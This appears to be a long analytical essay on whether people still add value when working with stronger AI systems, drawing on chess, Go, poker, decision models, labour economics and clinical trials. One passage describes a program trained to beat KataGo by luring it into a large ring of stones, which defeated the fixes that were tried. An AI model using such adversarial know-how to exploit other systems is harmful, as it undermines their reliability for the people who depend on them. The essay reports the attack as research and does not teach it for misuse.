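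The main obstacle is the number of games. A run of 126 draws is unlikely if decisive games are at all common. Let *p* be the share of games that someone wins. The largest *p* that leaves at least a 5% chance of such a run is given by

$$(1-p)^{126} = 0.05, \qquad p \approx 2.3\%$$

Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, similarly puts the share of draws in many events at around 98%. At that rate, an expert who won every decisive game would still score only 51%, an advantage of about 7 Elo points. If the expert more realistically won three out of four decisive games, it would take about 30 decisive games to have an 80% chance of telling this apart from luck. With one decisive game in 50, that means about 1,500 games, roughly the number played in eleven world finals.

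Unbalanced openings, each played twice with colours reversed, would greatly reduce the number. If a quarter of the pairs ended unequally, 120 pairs would be enough. Both sides would need the same engine version, endgame tables and computing time per move. The five-day limit would remain so that the expert has time to think. The organisers would have to exclude clerical errors and forfeits, or at least count them separately, because they could hide the effect. They should also record each move on which the expert overruled the engine.

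Fixed openings remove the preparation that players like Edwards and Morrow thought so important, so a second series could start from the normal position, with the expert's own opening book against one that software had built automatically. An expert's time also costs money, so a third version should let the novice spend the same amount on more computing.

Correspondence players have begun to try parts of this for other reasons. Nickel described a tournament that began in November 2025 to test a scoring system by Venceslav Rutar, a retired physicist. A win earns five points, and a draw can be split 3–1 in favour of the player with more material left. According to *ICCF tries to value draws* (Uski, 2025), another federation event uses unbalanced openings like those in the engine championship. Both formats should separate the players better. But every entrant is still a person with an engine,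 so the standings can't show how much the person contributes. Rutar's system also changes the game, since a player who sacrifices a pawn for an attack that leads to a draw now loses points.

### Checkers, Go and poker

Chess has the best records of human-AI teams playing against programs, so estimates of how long people remained useful are much rougher for other games.

In checkers, the program Chinook lost a match to the world champion, Marion Tinsley, in 1992. In a 1994 rematch they drew all six games before Tinsley withdrew through illness. By 2007 Chinook's developers had proved that checkers is a draw with perfect play, and the program could no longer lose from the normal starting position. A human partner can't improve on that against an opponent who makes no mistakes, although a partner who knew which positions confuse people might help the program beat weaker players more often. Among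 the strongest players, the hybrid period therefore ended by 2007 at the latest. It is unclear when it ended in practice, because there was no series of contests between teams and programs alone.

Human partners stopped being useful sooner in Go. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 in March 2016. In the game it lost, AlphaGo wrongly evaluated itself as winning for several moves after a surprising move by Lee. In the comment that avturchin reposted, Gwern allowed that a player as strong as Lee might have spotted such "delusions" and so been of some use as a partner. By May 2017, when a later version called Master beat the top-ranked Ke Jie, Gwern thought people were so far behind that they would only have been a liability. He added that anyone who doubted this still had to account for AlphaGo Zero, which soon surpassed Master. He concluded that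 the hybrid period in Go had lasted a year at best.

That is a reasonable inference, but nobody tested it. At the May 2017 event, two professionals played each other, each alternating moves with AlphaGo as a partner. Because both sides had the program, the game, like Kasparov's match at León, couldn't show whether a professional with AlphaGo was better than AlphaGo alone.

Gwern's figure of a decade for chess fits only the faster games. In correspondence chess, champions in the 2010s still won several more games than they lost, and Edwards could describe specific moves where he had improved on the engines. If those improvements were real, the hybrid period in correspondence chess lasted closer to two decades. The comparison with Go supports Gwern's view that more research would have shortened the period in chess. People can help a strong program while it still makes errors they can recognise,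 and AlphaGo passed through that stage in months.

People have beaten very strong Go programs since then. In 2022 a group of researchers including Tony Wang and Adam Gleave trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the best publicly available Go programs. Their program was poor at ordinary Go, and amateurs could beat it. But it had learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then to surround the ring. KataGo did not react to the threat until it was too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur in the group, learned the trick and in early 2023 won 14 games out of 15 without a computer's help during play. The group later tested three ways to fix the weakness, and newly trained attacking programs overcame all three.

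These wins show that a program far stronger than people can still make errors that a person could catch. Someone who knew about the trick could watch for rings and save KataGo from losing to an opponent who used it, so in those games the team would be better than the program alone. The person would be preventing a rare but catastrophic error, so an ordinary series of games would probably not reveal the benefit. The wins don't show that the person would improve KataGo's play against other opponents. It also took a program to find the weakness, and a program could presumably be trained to watch for it, so the person might not be needed for long.

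Poker is a useful case because, unlike in chess and Go, players can't see everything their opponents have. In early 2017 the program Libratus beat four professionals over 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em, where players can bet all their chips. A similar program had lost to professionals less than two years earlier. In 2019 the program Pluribus beat professionals in six-player games. Online poker sites generally forbid software help during play, so there is no public competition between human-AI teams and programs, and the length of the hybrid period is unknown.

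A person might still help a poker program win more from weak opponents. Programs like Libratus aim for a strategy that no opponent can exploit, rather than one that takes the most money from a bad player. A human partner who knew that a particular opponent bluffed too often could suggest calling more. But a program can also track how often someone bluffs, and it has a better memory.

### Whether games are a guide to other work

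Hidden cards didn't keep people ahead in poker for long, which partly answers the objection that chess, with its limited moves and complete information, is a poor guide to other work. A stronger form of the objection is that games have fixed rules and an agreed score, and a program can practise by playing itself millions of times. Someone running a company or choosing a research topic has none of these. Chess also differs from most work because once both sides play well enough to draw, neither can do better against a careful opponent. Software or a medical treatment can nearly always be improved, which leaves more room for people to contribute and for AI to get better.

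Gwern replied that Kasparov and Cowen had generalised from chess while it suited them. He also called it irresponsible of them to encourage complacency, because it should have been obvious that engines would keep improving until the human partner was a net liability. The criticism of Kasparov and Cowen is fair, but it doesn't answer the objection that chess is a poor guide to other work. If the objection is right, it applied when centaurs were winning and still applies now that they aren't. Chess is no longer evidence that human-AI teams last, but working out how soon they end in other fields requires evidence from those fields.

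## When a person improves a stronger AI: formal models

Chess and Go show that people can stop adding anything to an AI's play, but they don't show when this happens in other kinds of work. Formal models can help because they give the conditions under which a person adds something to an AI that is already stronger. One can then look for those conditions in a particular job.

### Why a team can be worse than its AI

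Decision theory partly supports the argument that a team can never be worse than its AI because the person can always accept the AI's choice. More information never harms someone who uses it perfectly, since they can ignore whatever is useless. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, define the value of information as the largest reduction it could bring in the average loss from a decision. Write *v*(*A*) for the value of an AI's recommendation, and *v*(*A*, *H*) for its value together with what a person knows. The person's knowledge then adds

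$$v(A,H) - v(A) \ge 0$$

So an ideal team does at least as well as its AI alone. But the formula assumes that someone combines the two sources of information optimally, which includes knowing when to overrule the AI. It also leaves out the cost of the person's time.

A person and an AI can combine their information badly by counting the same evidence twice. Suppose one patient in five has a disease, a suspicious scan is three times as likely in patients who have it, and treatment makes sense only above a 50% chance of disease. A doctor who sees a suspicious scan should raise the odds from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of 43%, and not treat the patient. An AI then examines the same scan and reports that it triples the odds. If the doctor mistakes this for independent evidence, the odds become 9:4, or 69%, and the patient gets a treatment that neither the doctor nor the AI would have chosen alone.

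Amin and colleagues work out what this mistake does as an AI improves. The result depends on how much of the AI's information the person already has:

- With little overlap, the team is best at first and the AI alone is best later.
- With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes the person worse. A better AI makes the team best for a while, and then the AI alone takes over.
- With a lot of overlap there is no hybrid period. The best arrangement goes straight from the person alone to the AI alone.

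In all three cases, the AI alone eventually outperforms the human-AI team if it keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. If people learned to discount shared evidence, the hybrid period would last longer.

Even people who reason well about their own evidence can make a team worse. Suppose a doctor and an AI each estimate the chance that a patient is ill, and that both are calibrated, so that 90% of the patients to whom either gives a 90% chance really are ill. Here is how 150 patients might turn out:

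| Patients | Doctor's estimate | AI's estimate | Actually ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90% | 90% | 90 |
| 40 | 40% | 40% | 20 |
| 10 | 90% | 40% | 0 |
| 10 | 40% | 90% | 0 |

If the doctor works alone and calls a patient ill whenever the estimated chance of illness is above 50%, 120 of the 150 diagnoses are right. The AI alone also gets 120 right. If they average their estimates, or follow whichever is more confident, they call the last 20 patients ill and get only 110 right.

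Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, proved that this problem is general. Any fixed rule that turns calibrated estimates into yes-or-no answers will sometimes do worse than the less accurate partner, unless it essentially always follows the same partner. A team can still safely follow a partner who is completely certain. The AI can therefore make the decisions while the person overrules only obvious mistakes, though being 95% sure of a mistake isn't enough.

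The theorem concerns guarantees, and a team that keeps records can do much better. In the example, anyone who checked past cases would notice that the patient was healthy whenever the doctor and the AI disagreed. A rule based on this pattern gets 130 right, more than either alone.

Software can also learn from such records how much weight to give the person. *Effective Generative AI* (Saghafian and Idan, 2024) describes work with the Mayo Clinic to predict which transplant patients were likely to return to hospital. An algorithm clearly beat the best human expert, but it did better still after the researchers fed experts' intuitions into it. So the weaker partner can have information that the stronger one lacks. This advantage would disappear once the algorithm's data covered whatever the experts were noticing.

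### How good a reviewer has to be

The simplest hybrid team is an AI that makes decisions and a person who reviews them. Suppose the AI errs in a share *e* of decisions. The reviewer corrects a share *s* of the errors and spoils a share *f* of the right answers. The change in accuracy is

$$\Delta = e \cdot s - (1-e) \cdot f$$

In the earlier invented example, the person corrected 5 of the AI's 20 errors and changed 10 of its 80 right answers to wrong ones, so *s* is 25% and *f* is 12.5%.

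As the AI improves, a reviewer has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil. When the AI errs in 10% of decisions, a reviewer who catches half of the errors helps only if *f* is below about 5.6%. The limit falls to 0.5% when the AI errs in 1% of decisions, and to 0.05%, or about one spoiled answer per 2,000 right ones, when it errs in 0.1%.

A reviewer whose skill stays the same can therefore go from helpful to harmful as the AI improves. Someone who corrects half the AI's errors and spoils 1% of its right answers adds 4.1 percentage points of accuracy when the AI's error rate is 10%, but subtracts about half a point when it is 1%.

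Reviewers could reduce *f* by overruling the AI less often, but they would usually catch fewer errors too. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) found this tradeoff when it compared two arrangements. In one, people saw the AI's advice before making their final choice. In the other, a person and the AI decided separately, and a second person, the tie-breaker, settled any disagreement. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice rejected it 80% of the time, while tie-breakers rejected it 47% of the time. The arrangement with tie-breakers was still more accurate overall, because the AI was right in 77% of cases and tie-breakers accepted its right answers more often.

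### When a review costs more than it saves

Now suppose that the reviewer never spoils a right answer. This is very generous, but it lets us look at cost separately. With a loss of *L* for each error and a cost of *c* for each review, the net saving per decision is

$$e \cdot s \cdot L - c$$

With *s* still at one half and a review costing $2, the savings are:

| AI's error rate | Saving before cost, at $1,000 per error | After paying for the review | Saving before cost, at $1 million per error |
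|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $50 | $48 | $50,000 |
| 1% | $5 | $3 | $5,000 |
| 0.1% | $0.50 | −$1.50 | $500 |

When each error costs $1,000, the reviewer is worth paying for only if the AI's error rate is above 0.4%. At 0.1%, the reviewer still makes the team more accurate but costs more than the errors would. If each error costs $1 million, the break-even rate falls to four errors per million decisions.

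Higher stakes don't make a reviewer worth having if they spoil too many right answers, because those mistakes also become more expensive. Higher stakes do help if the reviewer's mistakes cost much less than the AI's. Suppose the reviewer can only delay a decision, and a needless delay costs $1,000 while an undetected error costs $1 million. The reviewer can then make 1,000 times as many needless interventions before doing more harm than good as they could if both mistakes cost the same. This is a good reason to let people stop an AI's decisions rather than change them.

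The human reviewer also has to be worth more than other uses of the $2. If a second AI can catch 40% of the errors for a few cents, an error rate of 1% falls to 0.6% before the human review, and the amount the reviewer saves falls from $5 to $3. It falls further if the reviewer tends to catch the same errors as the second AI.

Human review remains worthwhile for longer if people check only the doubtful cases. Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* reports that Alex Moehring of Purdue University suggests automating the decisions in which the AI is confident and giving people the harder ones. Suppose an AI errs in 1% of decisions but can pick out 5% of its cases that contain 80% of its errors. The error rate among those cases is 16%, so each $2 review saves $80. In the other 95% of cases, a review saves about $1, which is less than it costs.

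Sorting cases this way keeps the remaining reviewers useful, but the team needs only about a twentieth as many. The number depends on both the AI's accuracy and how well it identifies the cases it is likely to get wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other only 29.6%.

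More accurate AI can also lead to more total errors if people use it more. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency that receives three times as many applications because AI has made them easier to prepare. Even if better screening halves the agency's error rate, harmful approvals rise by half. This increase makes review more important to the public, but it doesn't change whether the next review is worth $2.

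### Keeping reviewers attentive

The calculations so far hold *s* at one half as the AI improves, but in practice *s* may fall. According to *Flow-by-Flow*, inspectors miss rare targets disproportionately often, so checking a very accurate AI can take more work than checking a less accurate one.

Paying people to stay alert also gets harder as the AI improves. Suppose a careful review costs the reviewer $2 worth of effort, and the employer can't see the effort but pays a reward for every correct final answer. If the AI errs in 10% of decisions and a careful reviewer catches half the errors, the effort raises the chance of a reward by 5 percentage points, so the reward must be at least $40 to make the effort worthwhile. At a 1% error rate it must be at least $400, far more than the $5 that the review saves. A reviewer who accepts everything would still collect that reward 99% of the time.

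Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a Knowledge at Wharton article on their research, a firm may respond by delaying better AI, choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged, or dropping the reviewer and accepting occasional failures. The last option would shed a person who could still have improved the results.

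Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, proved a general version of the result. If pay rises linearly with the number of correct answers, maintaining any given level of effort requires pay that grows at least in proportion to 1/*e*. For more elaborate rules, such as a bonus for a perfect batch, and a reviewer who doesn't mind risk, they proved only that pay must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of 1/*e*. As the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, the first requirement grows a hundredfold and the second only threefold.

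The result also assumes that pay can't go below zero. A reviewer who had to cover the firm's $1,000 loss from each missed error would have good reason to be careful at a 1% error rate, though few employees could accept such terms.

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors. If the employer inserts a known error in 5% of cases and pays $80 for each one caught, a careful reviewer who catches half of them earns an average of $2 per case, however accurate the AI is. Planted errors also let the employer measure *s* directly. But they have to resemble the AI's real errors, or reviewers will learn to spot only the planted ones. And because the reviewer's effort still costs $2 per case, the break-even point remains 0.4%.

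Reviewers may also lose the skill to find errors. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) simulated a society in which people hand more work to AI as it improves and forget how to do what they hand over. When AI capability was below 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, human capability stayed above 0.80. It fell to 0.59 when AI capability reached 0.85, and to 0.16 at 0.90. Where this drop occurs depends on assumed values for factors such as peer pressure and the share of tasks that AI can do, so the numbers aren't a forecast. But the feedback that causes the drop is plausible, and it would shorten the hybrid period.

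### Choosing tools, handling exceptions and setting aims

The error model shows why human input on single decisions mostly adds error once the AI is much better than the person. Ciancarini and Pareschi suggest that people may still be useful for choosing tools, handling exceptions and setting aims, but they don't test whether AI could take over each of these tasks in turn.

Choosing tools looks the easiest to automate, because someone can check which tool works best. Cachon considers it an "incredibly powerful skill" to know when to let AI take a task and when to step in. But software can try several models on a sample of the work, record which did best on each kind of case, and send new cases to that model. In the OpenAI project, Codex was already writing the tools it lacked, although the engineers asked it what was missing.

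Handling exceptions is harder to automate, because the AI may fail to detect them. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) suggests that people may also be harder to fool deliberately, which fits KataGo's loss to a trick that a human player could have recognised. But the next version of the AI can learn from each exception that people resolve. The exceptions that remain will tend to be hard for people too, and people who see only a few a year get little practice. This work could last a long time in fields where conditions keep changing, but it probably needs fewer and fewer people.

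The best case for a lasting human role is in setting aims. In *The Boundaries of Automation*, Fourati, Schütze and colleagues (2026) distinguish three reasons people might continue to take part in work with AI. One is that people may have abilities the AI lacks, but Fourati and colleagues don't expect this reason to last, because an AI could acquire the same abilities or get better results in some other way. Another is that taking part may be valuable for its own sake, for instance because a student learns from it or a doctor has to answer for a treatment.

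The third reason, which they call target emergence, is that some aims form only during the work. Suppose a buyer thinks at first that quality and cost matter equally. After seeing several designs, the buyer notices that they all cost about the same and starts to care mostly about quality. Even a perfect AI couldn't have read the final preference from the buyer's mind at the start, because the buyer hadn't formed it yet.

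This is a convincing argument that somebody has to react to proposals, but a weaker one for hybrid teams. People who change their minds about a house after seeing the architect's first drawings are still clients, not members of the design team. Fourati and colleagues limit the argument to aims that depend on the participant's own evaluations, and they count occasional approval as participation. Their conclusion could therefore hold even if AI did all the work and people only looked at the results.

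*Human-AI Complementarity* similarly points out that people are by definition more accurate than AI about human preferences, but this applies only to their own preferences. A product manager who decides what a million customers want is predicting other people's preferences, and an AI with more data might predict them better. An artist is harder to classify. If a novelist works out what a book should be by rewriting an AI's drafts, the book would be different without the novelist, but there may be no agreed way to say whether it would be worse.

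### O-ring automation

Some economists expect automation to make the remaining human tasks more valuable. Their argument builds on Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In that model, the quality of each task multiplies the quality of the others, so one badly done task can ruin the whole product.

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies this to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over some of them, the worker has more time for the rest and does them better. *The Last Ten Per Cent* (Gans) gives the example of a lawyer who no longer has to review routine documents and can take more care over strategy.

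Suppose a person has eight hours to do a job with four tasks. Quality on each task rises in proportion to the time spent, from 0 up to 1 at four hours, and output is the product of the four qualities. Working alone, the person spends two hours on each task and produces 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.06. If a machine does two of the tasks at a quality of 0.5, no better than the person did, the person can spend four hours on each of the other two and do them perfectly. Output rises to 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 0.25, four times as much.

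Now suppose the machine improves equally at all four tasks, reaching quality *m* on each. If it does two tasks and the person does the other two perfectly, the team produces *m*², while the machine alone produces *m*⁴.

| Machine quality *m* | Team | Machine alone | What the person adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.02 |

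At first, a better machine makes the person more valuable, because the person's work multiplies the value of the machine's better work. Later the person becomes less valuable, because the machine can do the person's tasks nearly as well. Gans similarly warns that wages become less predictable once full automation is credible, because the firm then has a better alternative to the worker.

The argument also requires that the worker be able to use the extra time to improve the remaining tasks, which is more likely for a negotiation than for data entry. Demand must also grow enough to keep the same number of people busy. If each lawyer can handle four times as many cases but clients bring only twice as many, half the lawyers are no longer needed, even though the remaining ones are more valuable than before.

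Marginal Revolution's *O-Ring Automation* (2026) treats Gans and Goldfarb's paper as further evidence that labour's share of income is unlikely to collapse. That goes further than the paper, which shows that labour income can rise under partial automation. When human work at a bottleneck is highly valuable, firms also have a strong reason to automate it. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which machines get better at each task as data accumulate. If more data can raise the machines' productivity without bound, automation keeps spreading and is complete in the limit, even when the tasks are complements.

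The path to that limit may look good for workers for a long time. In Korinek and Suh's model (*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, 2024), early automation raises the total wage bill, which then peaks and falls as the share of automated tasks approaches one. Wages per job can be even more misleading. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) shows that average pay in the remaining human jobs can hold steady or rise while total labour income collapses, because there are fewer of those jobs. So high pay for the people who remain on a hybrid team doesn't show that the team will last.

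People may also lose several related tasks at once. *Workflows and Automation* models groups of tasks in which doing one makes people better at the others. For example, an engineer might keep writing some routine code to understand the system well enough to design it. Automating the first few tasks in such a group has little effect, because people continue to do some of them for practice. Automating the rest removes the reason to practise, so it becomes efficient to hand over the whole group at once.

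### Comparative advantage

People can still have useful work when AI is better than they are at everything. The economist David Ricardo showed two centuries ago that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is more productive in every industry. The gains depend on what each country gives up to produce something.

Suppose an AI can make 100 designs or do 10 inspections in an hour, while a person can make one design or do one inspection. The AI gives up ten designs for each inspection it does, while a person gives up only one. A person who spends an hour inspecting therefore saves the AI six minutes, enough to make ten more designs.

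Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, consider an AI that surpasses people as far as people surpass ants. It might still trade with people, because its time has other uses. But people don't hire ants, because explaining the job would take more effort than the ants' work is worth.

The same problem can break up a hybrid team. In the example above, the person's hour is worth six minutes of AI time. If handing over the work, waiting for the answer and checking it takes more than six minutes of AI time, the AI should do its own inspections. Comparative advantage may still keep people employed outside teams with AI, such as in a restaurant whose customers work for AI-run companies or own shares in them.

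It also doesn't guarantee good pay. If an hour of AI time costs $200, an hour of the inspector's time is worth at most $20. If the price of AI time falls to $2 an hour, that maximum falls to 20 cents.

### Restrepo's model of work after general AI

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) models the whole economy, assuming that AI becomes able to do every kind of valuable work given enough computing power, and that computing power is always finite but grows without limit. This growth may eventually make it worthwhile to use AI even for tasks it does very inefficiently.

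Restrepo separates bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, from supplementary work. If bottleneck work stayed fixed while the rest of the economy grew, the value of that work would rise without limit. Restrepo's possible examples include producing energy and advancing science. The economy can grow indefinitely without more supplementary work, which might include crafts, hospitality and literature.

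In the long run, AI does at least part of every kind of bottleneck work. If AI specialised in some bottlenecks and left others to people, as comparative advantage seems to imply it should, output in AI's part would keep growing while output in the human part stayed fixed. The human part would hold back everything else, so it would eventually be worth using computing power there too. Restrepo adds that Ricardo's theory never required both countries to specialise, since a country much larger than the other may produce both goods.

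If all work is a bottleneck, total output approaches

$$Y = A\,(Q + C)$$

where *Q* is the economy's computing power, *C* is the computing power it would take to replace all human work, and *A* is the output from one unit of computing power. Before general AI, human work and computing power can multiply each other, so that each makes the other more valuable. In the long run they only add up. A person is worth the computing power they save, and total wages stay at *A* × *C* however large the economy becomes. Labour's share of income is *C* / (*Q* + *C*), which falls towards zero as *Q* grows.

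People in this economy still pass the removal test in a narrow sense, because producing the same output without them would take more computing power. But hybrid teams no longer have any synergy, since a person and an AI produce the same total together as they would apart. Even a small loss from coordination is therefore a reason to separate them.

Restrepo is fairly optimistic about workers' incomes. If computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources, workers as a group earn at least as much as before general AI. If they earned less, some of them could produce more by setting up a zone without AI and working as they used to. The argument weakens if the zone also needs land or energy that AI companies can outbid it for. There would be no hybrid teams in such a zone, or in the supplementary work that Restrepo thinks people might keep to themselves.

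The model doesn't give a date for any of this. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations per second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. By those figures, eight billion brains together have at least 80,000 times the capacity of all computers, though the comparison is crude because an AI may need much more or less computing power than a brain for the same job. Wages may also give little warning. If the pace of automation depends on new algorithms, people who do the last task that AI can't do earn extra because their skill is scarce, and their pay drops suddenly when AI learns it.

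Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, commend Restrepo for defining general AI in economic terms. The definition also makes explicit an assumption that someone could dispute, that AI can eventually do every task at some finite cost. Gans and Goldfarb's result instead depends on a human bottleneck remaining. If there were even one essential task that AI could not do at any cost, growth would still depend on the people who do it.

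## Controlled experiments on people working with AI

In the formal models, a person improves a stronger AI's output only by correcting more errors than they introduce. Controlled experiments can measure whether people do this if the researchers also record how well the AI does alone.

### Why the AI also has to work alone

Answering the question requires an experiment with three groups, or arms, given the same tasks: people working alone, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. Most experiments leave out the AI-only arm. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), for example, doctors named the right diagnosis among their top three in 65% of consultations without AI and 75% with it. The AI helped the doctors, but it might have scored 60% or 95% by itself. If it had scored 95%, the doctors would have been turning right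 answers into wrong ones, and even a larger trial with the same two arms could not show this.

An AI-only arm costs little, since nobody has to recruit or pay participants for it, and a proposal from Stanford would make it standard. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* describes "centaur evaluations", which score a person and an AI working together under fixed budgets:

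$$Y = f(K, L)$$

Here *Y* is performance, *K* is the computing the AI may use and *L* is minutes of human time. Evaluators would report *f*(0, *L*) for people alone, *f*(*K*, 0) for the AI alone and *f*(*K*, *L*) for the team, along with how much one more minute of human time changes performance. This is close to the $1,000 budget test, because they can compare the extra minute with the computing the same money would buy.

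Andreas Haupt, who works on the project, argues that if researchers measure only how well AI does human tasks, developers will make it better at those tasks but not at working with people. That may be right, but the same measurements would also show when an extra minute of human work no longer added anything. The lab is still preparing its own evaluations and has no results yet.

### The 2024 baseline

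The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments with the three arms, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Because the experiments scored performance differently, the researchers converted each result to Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. A synergy of −0.23 means that the team scored 0.23 standard deviations below the better of the human alone and the AI alone.

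| Experiments | Average synergy (*g*) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19 |
| Person better than AI when each works alone | +0.46 |
| AI better than person when each works alone | −0.54 |

Augmentation averaged +0.64, so AI helped people considerably in experiments where people, on average, lowered the team's performance. The figure for creative tasks is based on only 34 results and could be zero, but it is reliably higher than the figure for choices.

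The final two rows matter most for whether teams last. If the averages are any guide, the hybrid period in a task ends at about the time the AI overtakes the people who do it. But this is an inference from experiments on different tasks, and none of them followed one task while the AI overtook the people.

The method also slightly underestimates synergy. When a person and an AI are equally good, chance will put one of them ahead in the experiment, and the team is then compared with that higher score. If chance typically moves each score by 0.15 standard deviations, the higher score will be too high by 0.15/√π on average, or about 0.08. That would be a noticeable part of the overall −0.23 but far too little to explain the −0.54.

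In more than 95% of the systems, the person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision, so the averages mostly describe that arrangement, which is rather unpromising when the AI is stronger. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. The average synergy across their four results was +0.22, but with so few results this could easily be chance. Having the AI explain its answers or give its confidence made no detectable difference, although much of the research had concentrated on those features.

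### Whether the pattern has held

Most of those AI systems were simple classifiers, not today's language models. AutoAnalysis, the successor study of October 2026, covers only generative AI and hardly overlaps with the earlier set. Vaccaro and colleagues had AI agents do nearly all of the reviewing, from finding the papers to extracting the numbers, and they themselves checked samples of 30 papers at each stage.

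Augmentation was +0.53. Among the 54 experiments that measured the AI alone, synergy was −0.35, or −0.20 without the outliers. The pattern has held, but these results don't show that synergy has got worse since 2024, because the margins of error overlap (−0.52 to −0.18 now, −0.39 to −0.07 before) and the tasks are different.

More encouragingly for teams, synergy was higher in experiments where people and AI handled different parts of the task. This finding needs follow-up because the researchers tested many such features without correcting for the number of tests, and the experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

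Reviews confined to medicine agree. HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* summarises an analysis of 52 clinical studies, in which teams rarely did better than both the human alone and the AI alone, and junior doctors gained more from AI than senior ones. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten peer-reviewed studies of clinicians using language models that met its criteria by June 2025. In those that compared clinicians alone, AI alone and the two together, the team did not consistently beat the AI.

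### Doctors, doctors with a model, and the model alone

Medical diagnosis has the best series of three-way comparisons. In the first, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases in late 2023. The cases came from real patients and had never been published, so the model could not have seen them in training. All the doctors could use their normal reference sources, and half also had GPT-4. Graders who didn't know which doctors had GPT-4 scored each doctor's full reasoning, including the evidence for and against each diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

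The median score was 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) used the same cases and scoring system about a year later, with 70 doctors and a customised GPT-4. Some doctors pasted the whole case into the AI at the start. Others first wrote down their own answers, then gave the AI the case and their answers. In the second arrangement, the AI was supposed to analyse the case independently and then list where it agreed and disagreed with the doctor.

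Newer trials tested doctors in other specialties. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists, on difficult cases. Those in the AI arm answered first, then could revise their answers after seeing a suggestion that GPT-5 had prepared beforehand. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design with 46 dermatologists and multiple-choice questions. Its AI system was built on the open model Llama 4 Scout and cited medical literature for its answers.

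| Trial | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone | Synergy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General medicine, GPT-4, 2023 | 74% | 76% | 92% | −16 |
| General medicine, customised GPT-4, 2024–25 | 75% | 82% to 85% | 87% to 90% | −2 to −8 |
| Kidney disease, GPT-5 | 37% | 58% | 77% | −20 |
| Skin disease, Llama 4 Scout | 71% | 83% | 88% | −5 |

The second row gives ranges because the trial had two arrangements and because Everett and colleagues report the AI's own score as 90% in their summary and 87% in their results. They based that score on only 30 answers and found no statistically significant difference between it and the team scores. The AI-only figure in the last row is calculated from the counts of right and wrong answers that Chanda and colleagues published.

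No team in the table beat its AI. AI did help doctors in the three later trials, and in the second the team came close to the AI's score. *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, a much smaller comparison, reported practically a tie, with the team averaging 33.6 points and the AI 33.8.

The scores for the AI alone depended on some human work that they don't show. Doctors had examined the patients, ordered the tests and written up the results, and in the 2023 trial the researchers also wrote and refined the instructions for GPT-4. These people contributed before the test began, as the owner of a chess engine does by building its opening book. The trials measure only what a doctor adds between reading a tidy summary and naming a diagnosis. AI is also not always the stronger partner. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review of 4,609 studies in which language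 models beat the people they were compared with only 33% of the time, and less often when the tasks were realistic and the clinicians were experienced.

### Why the doctors gained so little

People have offered several explanations for the 2023 result. The doctors may have treated GPT-4 as a search engine, asking narrow questions instead of giving it the whole case. They may also have written poor instructions, or dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impression. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial tested none of these explanations.

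The kidney trial provides better evidence about dismissed suggestions. In 178 answers, the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. After seeing GPT-5's answer, the doctors changed to a right answer in only 85 of these cases, or about half. Just one answer went from right to wrong after bad advice. The doctors did not write any instructions for GPT-5, so poor prompting can't explain why they rejected so many right answers.

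Doctors in the AI arm scored 25% before seeing any suggestion, compared with 37% for those who worked without AI. Perhaps they put in less effort because they knew help was coming. Comparing the AI arm's scores before and after the suggestions would give a benefit of 32 points, but comparing the two randomised groups gives 20. The skin trial used only the before-and-after comparison, so its 12-point gain may also be too high.

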